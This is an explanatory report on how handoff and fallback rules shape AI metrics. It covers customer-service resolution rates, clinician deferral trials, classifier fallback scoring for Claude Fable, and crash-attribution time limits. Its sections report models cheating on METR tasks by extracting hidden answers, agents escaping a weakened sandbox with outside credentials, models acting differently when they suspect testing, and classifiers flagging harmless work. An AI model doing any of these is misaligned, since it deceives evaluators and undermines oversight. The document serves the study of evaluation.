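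Other vendors have their own rules for counting resolutions. In some Copilot Studio set-ups, a session that times out counts as resolved if no plan is still waiting for the user's input, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*. Zendesk, which competes with Intercom, complains that some platforms count abandoned chats as resolutions. It says its own count uses a 72-hour window and an AI assessment of whether the conversation solved the problem.

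How much difference can the rule make? Jovanović, in *The AI resolution rate gap*, counted 29,003 conversations that the AI agent of Outlearn, another competitor, handled between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 45.9% of them without a human and handed 5.7% to a person. In the remaining 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. If all of those silent visitors counted as resolved, the rate would be 94.3%. In general, with the agent's own closures taken at face value:

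resolution rate = 45.9% + 48.4% × share of silent visitors who got what they needed

If half of them did, the rate is 70%. Even the 45.9% is generous in one respect, because it counts conversations the agent closed whether or not the customer confirmed that the answer had helped.

Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve other vendors on 5 September 2026. Ten advertised a resolution figure, with a median of 74.5%, but only three defined a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations behind its figure. She notes that the Zendesk rule requires an AI to judge the reply relevant. This is a weaker test than confirming that the problem was solved, because a relevant reply can be wrong. Outlearn has an obvious interest in making its competitors' figures look inflated, but the arithmetic shows how much a resolution rate can depend on how customers who don't reply are counted, though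 not how many of those customers were left without the help they needed.

The available evidence on how often cases are wrongly marked as resolved is very thin. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest (2025) checked four weeks of tickets. Fin had been involved in 40 and had marked 16 as resolved. The customer judged that it had not solved 9 of those 16, which leaves 7 real resolutions in 40, or 17.5% (the post says 12.5%), instead of the reported 40%. With only 16 tickets, the 95% interval for the share wrongly marked runs from roughly 33% to 77%. The tickets also come from one dissatisfied customer who was judging an earlier version of Fin.

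The thread is more useful as evidence of how the rule works. Staff at this company sometimes corrected a wrong answer before the customer could ask for a person. Fin still recorded an assumed resolution, according to an earlier post by bosbeest in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. Intercom had announced at an event in May 2025 that it would stop billing for such conversations, but later said in the thread that the announcement was a mistake. Its current pricing page has the same rule, under which a conversation still counts as resolved when a staff member joins in, provided the customer had an answer and hadn't asked for more help.

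Intercom offers a partial check called the recontact rate, the share of conversations whose customer had another conversation resolved within the previous 24, 48 or 72 hours. It counts people who come back in a new conversation, including those with an unrelated question, but misses anyone who phones or gives up. A proper test would follow up a random sample of silent customers. No vendor or independent researcher appears to have published one.

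### Clinicians and withheld advice

An escalated conversation may not reach anyone. Microsoft counts a session as escalated once the transfer step runs, whether or not a live agent receives it. An agent who does receive it may know nothing about the customer's problem. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) reports survey data in which customers strongly disliked "cold" transfers, where the first agent passes on no context. These are more common than "warm" transfers, where the first agent explains the problem to the next.

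Even a well-informed person may do worse than usual on cases that an AI hands over. Researchers who evaluate an AI that defers to people often collect decisions from people working alone, then simulate the team by using the person's decision wherever the AI would have deferred. This assumes that people who know the AI has deferred decide as they would have without an AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions about every patient.

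The researchers built 45 cases from real patients. At least four physicians had established each patient's diagnosis from the records. Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model estimated how likely each cause was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see a selective version, which for some causes showed only a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians in this second group first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

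The researchers used the correct diagnoses, rather than the model's uncertainty, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. Most of these were wrong, but the researchers included a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. About 91% of the other 107 were correct, so clinicians still saw some wrong predictions. A real system wouldn't have the correct diagnoses, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions and show clinicians more wrong ones.

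For the decisions covered by the 28 predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice did clear damage, and withholding it undid some of the damage. When it was withheld, clinicians gave about as many unneeded treatments as they did without AI, but they still missed needed treatments as often as clinicians who saw the wrong advice. A simulation based on clinicians working alone would have predicted 31 missed treatments per 100 needed, but the observed number was 42.

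The rise from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that may suggest. The intervals are wide (31% to 53% for the 42% figure). Neither the overall fall in accuracy, from 62% to 55%, nor the rise in missed diagnoses (as opposed to missed treatments), from 39% to 46%, is significant. On diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, clinicians scored 63% without AI and 62% with the predictions withheld. Only the two AI groups were randomised, and everyone did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

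Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have read a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check. Alternatively, the causes for which the AI did show a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. But the researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

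Clinicians probably made better decisions overall with the selective system, even though they did worse on the decisions it left to them. For the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and which both AI groups saw, accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% in the selective group. Weighting the two sets of decisions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the selective system. However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and the researchers point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in these patients than giving an unneeded one.

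### Telling people that the AI deferred

The experiment by Bondi and colleagues suggests that it is better to tell people about a deferral, even if it can mislead them. In the experiment, 198 people each looked for animals in 80 deferred wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. For each photograph, participants learned that the model had deferred, saw the model's prediction, got both pieces of information or got neither.

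People who were told neither that the model had deferred nor what it had predicted were right 58.4% of the time. Those told only about the deferral were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

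The two experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew about a deferral with people who received the same photographs without knowing. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who knew about a deferral with clinicians who had no AI. People who are told about a deferral may do better than people who are handed the case without comment, and still do worse than they would have done with no AI.

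People were also still far from reliable after the three-point gain. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. People who didn't see the model's prediction were right only 50.5% of the time on the photographs it got wrong, compared with 66.3% on those it got right. The animals were often tiny or far away, which made the photographs hard for people as well as the model.

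The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If the human results are reweighted to match that full set, people are right about 60% of the time, hardly better than the model. The participants were paid volunteers with brief training, and the researchers doubt that the specific results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

### The mix of cases people receive

The recipient also gets an unusual mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested deferral methods on detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. The methods passed on about a tenth of all scans but 38% to 48% of the rarer category. That category, presumably the scans showing a collapsed lung, made up only 3.2% of the training scans. The researchers call it the "minority class", meaning a rare label, not a demographic group. They did not test whether deferral rates differed by patients' sex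 or ethnicity.

If a hospital had 10,000 scans with the same proportions, 321 would show a collapsed lung. The program would defer 1,000 scans, including 122 to 155 of those 321. Collapsed lungs would then appear in 12% to 16% of the deferred scans but only about 2% of the 9,000 that the program keeps. If the program called every kept scan clear, its error rate on those scans would be about 2%, even though it had detected no collapsed lungs.

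This pattern comes partly from training. A program is trained on few examples of rare cases, so its predictions for them are less certain and it defers more of them to people. When the researchers made one category of tweets rarer in the training data, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about 47% to about 92% with one method.

A lopsided set of cases can also affect the judgment of the person who receives it. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people whose images were 90% smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when smooth and non-smooth galaxies were equally common. They seem to have expected more variety. After giving the same answer many times in a row, people with lopsided sets were more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer.

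In the hospital example, 84% to 88% of the deferred scans would still show no collapsed lung. It is not known whether the galaxy result carries over to trained doctors. If it did, their additional mistakes would mainly be false alarms on those clear scans rather than missed cases. The researchers suggest warning recipients that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed.

### Is a handed-off case a safe one?

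Anyone who quotes an assistant's error rate on the cases it keeps as the risk for all users assumes that people are wrong no more often than that on the cases handed to them. In the wildlife data, the model was wrong on 2.2% of the photographs it kept, while people were wrong on about 40% of the ones it handed to them.

The clinical study helps explain such a gap. Clinicians in the selective group made the wrong treatment decision 17% of the time when they saw a prediction and 45% of the time when the AI withheld one, a gap of 28 percentage points. Without any AI, clinicians were wrong on 24% of the first set of decisions and 38% of the second, so half of the gap exists because the second set was harder. Another 7 points come from good advice improving decisions in the first set. The last 7 come from clinicians doing worse on the second set than they had done alone, though this difference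 might be due to chance.

Deferring those cases was probably still the better choice, because clinicians were right 55% of the time when the AI withheld its mostly wrong predictions and 50% of the time when it showed them. But clinicians were still wrong in 45% of the cases where the AI withheld its prediction, so deferring a case did not make it safe.

The effect on the overall error rate depends on how many cases go to people. The wildlife model deferred about 1% of its photographs, so even a 40% error rate among those raises the overall rate only from 2.2% to 2.6%. If it deferred a fifth of them and both error rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be almost 10%. In practice the rate would be lower, because the extra deferrals would include easier photographs. But many customer-service assistants hand over a large share of their conversations, and for them the results of the people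 who take over can easily affect the overall rate more than the assistant's own results do.

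## Cases handed to another model

When an assistant hands a case to another AI model, the user still gets an answer, but anyone scoring the assistant has to decide which model to credit. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a well-documented example because several companies tested them and differed in how they scored answers that came from another model. In the benchmarks these companies used, a case is one task or question.

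### How the fallback works

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's extra safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both models, lists what Fable 5's classifiers look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

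Opus 4.8 can answer a flagged question in Anthropic's apps, but the same question can go unanswered if it comes through the API, which connects developers' own software to the model, and the developer hasn't set up a fallback.

The switch can also happen partway through a task. A coding agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one job, and any of them can trigger a classifier. *Fallbacks*, a guide to evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "sticky routing", in which later requests can go straight to the fallback model without being flagged. A task that involved fallback may therefore contain work by both models.

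Many flagged requests are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later.

### Three scoring rules

Suppose an evaluator runs Fable on a benchmark and the classifiers flag some of the tasks. The remaining tasks are untouched, meaning that Fable did all the work on them. The evaluator can then do one of three things:

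- drop the flagged tasks, and divide the untouched tasks solved by all untouched tasks;
- credit Fable with the fallback's answers, and divide all tasks solved by all tasks, which gives a blended score;
- fail the flagged tasks, and divide the untouched tasks solved by all tasks.

A benchmark score that drops flagged tasks corresponds to a kept-case rate, and a blended score corresponds to an all-case rate, except that the scores count successes instead of errors. Counting flagged tasks as failures gives the score on unflagged tasks multiplied by coverage, the share of tasks not flagged. The result falls whenever the classifiers flag more tasks, even if the model is just as good.

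Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on whether a fallback model's answers count. Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, tested the September version of Fable with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. One test was SRE Bench, in which an agent has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code. Security analysts do this to study malware and attackers do it to find weaknesses, so a cybersecurity classifier is likely to flag it. Of the 262 tasks, 195 (74%) involved fallback. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% when the fallback's answers were credited and 10.69% when those tasks were counted as failures.

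These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 tasks solved. All 28 were among the 67 untouched tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the tasks it worked on alone. The other 32 were among the 195 tasks with fallback, a success rate of 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on work in a computer's command line, the classifiers flagged far fewer tasks and the choice of rule matters much less:

| Rule | SRE Bench (195 of 262 flagged) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (23 of 267 flagged) |
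|---|---|---|
| Drop flagged tasks | 28 ÷ 67 = 41.8% | 211 ÷ 244 = 86.5% |
| Credit the fallback (blended score) | 60 ÷ 262 = 22.9% | 227 ÷ 267 = 85.0% |
| Fail flagged tasks | 28 ÷ 262 = 10.7% | 211 ÷ 267 = 79.0% |

The SRE Bench calculation assumes that 262 is the number of separate tasks, not the total runs of a smaller set. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) confirms this. The benchmark consists of 262 different binaries (compiled programs), which its designers made from 19 original programs by varying the programming language, compiler settings and protections against analysis. Each binary comes with six questions, and an agent gets credit for solving it only if it answers all six. The published margin of error is also consistent with 262 separate tasks. For tests that it runs once, Vals AI reports the standard error across tasks. For 60 successes in 262, that is √(0.229 × 0.771 ÷ 261), or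 2.60 percentage points, which matches the published margin.

The 42% figure comes from only 67 tasks, so its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 54%. That interval assumes the tasks are independent, although many are variants of the same program.

### What each rule is good for

The blended score suits someone deciding whether to use the product with fallback on. A security analyst who gives Fable 5.1 work like this can expect the product to finish about 23% of the jobs, whichever model does them. But more than half of those successes involved an Opus model, so the score is a poor guide to what Fable itself can do. The score would also change if the evaluator chose a different fallback model.

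Counting flagged tasks as failures suits a developer who uses the API without a fallback and gets no answer when a classifier flags a request. It also gives a minimum for the model's ability, since Fable 5.1 solved those 28 tasks without help. If it had worked on all 262 tasks alone, it could have solved between 28 (11%) and 223 (85%).

A model's score can reflect refusals as well as skill. According to the UK AISI guide, a refusal typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The institute's software can mark refusals as errors instead, and can filter for tasks in which a fallback model answered. It can't always show why the switch happened, because Anthropic's API doesn't report which category triggered the classifier when the fallback answers.

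Dropping the flagged tasks shows how the model performs when the classifiers don't intervene, which is useful to a developer whose work rarely triggers them. But if the classifiers flag every task, nothing remains to score. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that this happened on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, and that Fable 5 still took first place. BestHub is a weak source for the ranking, but a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also gives the fallback rate on ProgramBench as 100%. If those tasks counted as failures, Fable 5 would score zero.

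A reader comparing scores on a leaderboard should check that they all follow the same rule. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI lists the blended score of 22.90% on SRE Bench. For what appears to be Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, it lists 5.83%, which counts flagged tasks as failures, rather than the blended score of 6.67%.

### Untouched tasks are a different test

The 42% for Fable 5.1 is not directly comparable with other models' results. According to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that helped create SRE Bench, the best of the first five models tested fully solved 31.5% of the 262 binaries. That model attempted all of them, including the ones on which the classifiers would have stopped Fable.

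The difference matters because some kinds of binary are much harder than others. The highest success rate among those five models was 66% on network-protocol programs, 8% on malware and zero on games. The totals don't show which kinds Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged. Suppose the 67 unflagged binaries were 40 network-protocol programs and 27 pieces of malware. A model with success rates of 66% and 8% would solve about 43% of them, so Fable 5.1's 42% would be unremarkable. If the 67 were mostly games and malware, 42% would be exceptional.

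A fair comparison scores both models on the same 67 tasks. (Even then, the other model may have refused some. Anthropic gave Opus 5 almost the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, including a block on searching compiled binaries for vulnerabilities.)

The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam seem to have made a comparison of this kind. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a test of long professional tasks that its designers developed with more than 250 industry experts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates for Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

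| | Tasks untouched by fallback | Tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5's 23.8% may cover only the tasks on which Fable 5 worked alone. The article doesn't explicitly say so, but that would explain why it gives GPT-5.5 two slightly different scores. If so, those tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the full set, and Fable 5's lower pass rate on the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 probably comes from Opus 4.8 being the weaker model. On SRE Bench, nobody can tell whether the fall from 42% to 16% comes from a weaker model or harder tasks.

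However, the article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which is inconsistent with its reported pass rates. If all of those tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. A rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. Perhaps the 35% includes tasks that Fable 5 refused at first but then finished itself, but the article doesn't give the task counts needed to check this.

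### The launch scores for Fable 5

The choice of scoring rule changed Fable 5's ranking most on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% and came second on Vals AI's leaderboard when the fallback model's answers were credited, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when flagged questions were counted as failed.

Even without a count of flagged questions, the two scores limit how many there could have been. The gap between them, 37.6% of all questions, consists of flagged questions that the fallback model answered correctly, so the classifiers flagged at least that share. They flagged at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly without any fallback. Its accuracy on the questions that weren't flagged was therefore between 89% and 100%. Its 94th place reflects how often the classifiers intervened and isn't evidence that Fable 5 is bad at science. On SRE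 Bench, the same method only places the flagged share between 12% and 89%, so evaluators should publish the count.

An average over many tests can hide the problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA. Counting the flagged tasks as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another evaluation company, published blended scores and reported how often fallback occurred. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, with fallback on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with fallback on 9% of questions. Counting those questions as failures would have given it a score between 44% and 53%. It led Opus 4.8, the runner-up and also the fallback model, by more than 7 points. Because Opus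 4.8 answered the flagged questions in both models' results, the blended score probably understates the underlying model's lead.

Reports also measure fallback in different units. Anthropic's figure at launch was under 5% of sessions. Kilo, which makes a coding tool, ran 445 sessions of benchmark tasks on launch day, and in 88 of them (20%) Fable 5 refused at least one step or handed it to Opus. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. The 8% is a share of tasks and the 4% is a share of tokens, so the two figures don't show that fallback halved.

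Anthropic can measure the effect of fallback more directly, because it can run the same weights with and without the classifiers. R&D World (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. According to the system card, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If fallback explains the whole gap, the switch lowered the success rate on those attempts by about 18 percentage points (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Evaluators usually have to estimate the success rate without handoffs, and those without access to Mythos can't repeat this comparison.

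### When the classifiers change

A blended score can go up or down without any change to the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June after a US export-control directive and brought it back on 1 July with a more cautious cybersecurity classifier. Mercor tested the launch version in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and repeated the tests in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The score on APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, fell from 65.5% to 54.8%.

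Almost all of the loss came from one half of the benchmark, where agents debug software using records like those of a live system. The score on that half fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. It fell by only 2 points on the other half and barely changed on Mercor's separate test of work in law, banking and consulting. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The uneven pattern supports that explanation, since a generally weaker model would probably have done worse elsewhere too.

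The fallback model can also start answering less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the classifiers in November's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in Anthropic's early testing than those in Fable 5.1, with drops of roughly 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If Fable 5.2 has a higher blended score than Fable 5.1, part of the gain may come from Opus answering less often. A blended score is therefore hard to interpret without the test date, the fallback model and the fallback share.

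### Safety results for the model and for the product

Safety results raise the same problem, because the classifiers are part of the product but not of the model. Anthropic says in the system card that it chose between testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 according to context, and that it labels which one it used. The choices differ by subject:

| Subject | What Anthropic tested or reported |
|---|---|
| Writing software exploits | Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8, because it falls back to it. |
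| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual harmlessness safeguards. Automated tests on novel weapons used the final Mythos 5. |
| Resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads | Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and extended the result to Fable 5. |
| Strength of the cybersecurity classifiers | Internal and external testers tried to get past them. Anthropic concluded that this is extremely difficult but not impossible. |

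A low harm rate for Fable is good evidence about the product under the conditions of the test, but much weaker evidence about the model. Suppose testers send Fable 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. The classifiers catch 980, and the fallback model gives no harmful help with any of them. The Fable model answers the other 20 and gives harmful help with 10. The product's harm rate is 1%, but the model's is 50% in the cases it answered. If the model had answered all 1,000, it might have helped with as few as 10 or as many as 990, so the 1% is compatible with either a very safe model or a very dangerous one.

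This matters because the classifiers can fail. If someone finds a way around them, the product's harm rate could rise overnight even though the model is the same. The classifiers also don't apply to some people, such as partners with access to Mythos or a thief who has copied the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. It still judges the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any of its earlier models.

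Results for the model can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating what the public can obtain. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers develop weapons, but a member of the public who asks Fable 5 the same questions should usually get an answer from Opus instead.

Some test results for Mythos still apply to Fable, because the classifiers screen for dangerous subjects and not for every kind of misbehaviour. One example is how often an agent escapes from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it can reach. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures are relevant to Fable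 users because the weights are the same, although a classifier might interrupt some of the attempts. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Evaluators face a similar choice when a model cheats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up (METR, 2026).

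METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
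| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if the runs in which it cheated are counted as failures. If those runs are counted as successes, its time horizon is nearly seven full-time working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

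Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them may also make GPT-5.6 Sol look more capable than it is. If the model cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the discarded runs are ones it would otherwise have failed.

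Counting a run as failed is easier to defend when the model cheated than when a classifier diverted the task to another model. Fable might have solved a diverted task, whereas a model that copies a hidden answer has not done what the task asked. But a model that cheated might still have been able to solve the task honestly, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

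## Harm that occurs after a person takes over

If a person takes over a task from an AI system and harm follows, the system may have caused it before the takeover, the person may have caused it afterwards, or both may have contributed. A company that publishes a harm rate for its system needs a rule for counting such harms. The simplest rule is to count a harm as the system's incident if the system was active within a set number of seconds, hours or days beforehand.

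Crash reporting for driver assistance uses explicit time limits of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Tesla counts a crash in FSD's record if FSD was active at any point in the 5 seconds before it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses 30 seconds in its order on crash reporting.

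### Five seconds or thirty

Suppose drivers cover 10 million miles with a system like FSD active. They have 10 crashes while it is active, 4 within 5 seconds after a takeover, and 3 more 5 to 30 seconds after one. The same drivers also cover 10 million miles by hand and have 20 crashes long after any takeover. Crashes that happen too long after a takeover to count in the system's record count in the manual record instead.

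| Time limit | System's crashes | System's rate per million miles | Manual crashes | Manual rate per million miles | System's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (active at impact) | 10 | 1.0 | 27 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 5 seconds | 14 | 1.4 | 23 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 17 | 1.7 | 20 | 2.0 | 15% |

All three rows describe the same 37 crashes. The choice of limit affects both sides of the comparison, because each crash removed from the system's record also makes manual driving look worse.

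Tesla says its 5-second rule is meant to include crashes in which the driver switches FSD off, or FSD aborts on its own, shortly before impact (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). This is clearly better than counting only crashes with FSD active at the moment of impact. But Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can take much longer than 5 seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Koopman expects that a 30-second limit would reveal more crashes to which FSD may have contributed.

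If a crash counts against a driving system only when it happens within a fixed time after the driver takes over, the record can omit crashes the system contributed to or include crashes it didn't. In one hypothetical crash, the system drifts towards a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel, overcorrects and hits another car 8 seconds later. In another, the driver leaves the highway, switches the system off and, 25 seconds later, hits a stationary car while looking at his phone. A 5-second limit excludes both crashes, although the system created the danger in the first. A 30-second limit includes both, although the driver caused the second.

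One way to test a limit is to compare the period after takeovers with ordinary manual driving. If the drivers in the example took over a million times and then drove at 40 mph, they covered about 280,000 miles between the 5th and the 30th second after a takeover. At the manual driving rate of 2 crashes per million miles, we would expect about 0.6 crashes by coincidence, but there were 3. Most of the 3 were therefore probably related to the takeover, though the numbers are small. Even then, the system may not be to blame, because drivers often take over when the road is about to get harder.

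The better limit depends on what it is used for. NHTSA is looking for possible defects and can investigate a report further, so including a coincidental crash does little damage, while missing a relevant one may hide a defect. A company that publishes a crash rate has no later step to remove crashes the driver caused, so a long limit can unfairly count them against its system. The company could publish the counts at several limits to show how much they depend on the limit chosen.

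Tesla also uses time limits when it scores its customers' driving. According to *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the score leaves out driving with FSD engaged and the 5 seconds after the driver disengages it. A metric version in *Safety Score Beta* leaves out only 3 seconds after Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, is disengaged.

None of these limits affects the all-case rate if a case is a whole trip, because a crash ten minutes after a takeover still happened on a trip that used the system.

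### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its order in June 2021, was already using the 30-second limit that year (NHTSA, 2021), and has kept it through three amendments. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Its reporting duty lasts three years from the date of issue, 24 April 2025.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved reporting to a new website in August 2021 but did not change the criteria. The second amendment, in April 2023, added a definition of "engaged", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Under the current definition, a system counts as engaged even if the driver only tried to switch it on during those 30 seconds and it did not turn on, which removes one possible dispute about who was in control.

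The third amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often started several days later. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and narrowed the range of minor crashes that operators of more highly automated vehicles have to report.

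For systems like FSD, which need constant supervision, a crash is now reportable if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash that meets none of these conditions but requires a tow truck is reportable only for more highly automated vehicles.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* produces crash counts rather than crash rates, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could reflect a more dangerous system, more use of it, or both.

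The counts also depend on which crashes a manufacturer hears about. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Better monitoring can therefore make a manufacturer look worse. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which summarises a Reuters report, says Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by then. But law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more such cars on the road and collects more real-time data than other companies. Tesla's reported complaint that the data could mislead consumers is fair if people read the counts as a ranking. It is a weak reason to abolish the order, as the presidential transition team had reportedly recommended, because NHTSA uses the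 reports to find defects, not to rank manufacturers.

Outsiders also can't use these reports to recalculate FSD's crash rate with a 30-second limit, because they would need FSD's own crashes and matching mileage. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the name of the system version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. Koopman says Tesla redacts more than any other company. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) could not specify which of the two systems was engaged in those crashes.

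### Where drivers switch the system on

The time limit determines which crashes count toward the system's crash rate. Even a perfect limit would not make assisted and manual miles comparable, because drivers choose where to use the system. If they use it on easy roads and drive the hard ones themselves, its crash rate will be lower than theirs even if it drives no better.

According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, highways accounted for 63% of FSD's North American miles in 2025, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove manually in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Small local roads accounted for 4% of FSD miles and 11% of those manual miles.

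How much could this matter? Tesla's estimates for average US driving put major collisions at roughly three times as many per mile off the highway as on it. If FSD and human drivers were equally safe on each type of road, with a highway rate of 1 and a non-highway rate of 3, the overall rates would be:

FSD: 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74

manual: 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.08

FSD's rate would be about 16% lower without FSD preventing a single crash.

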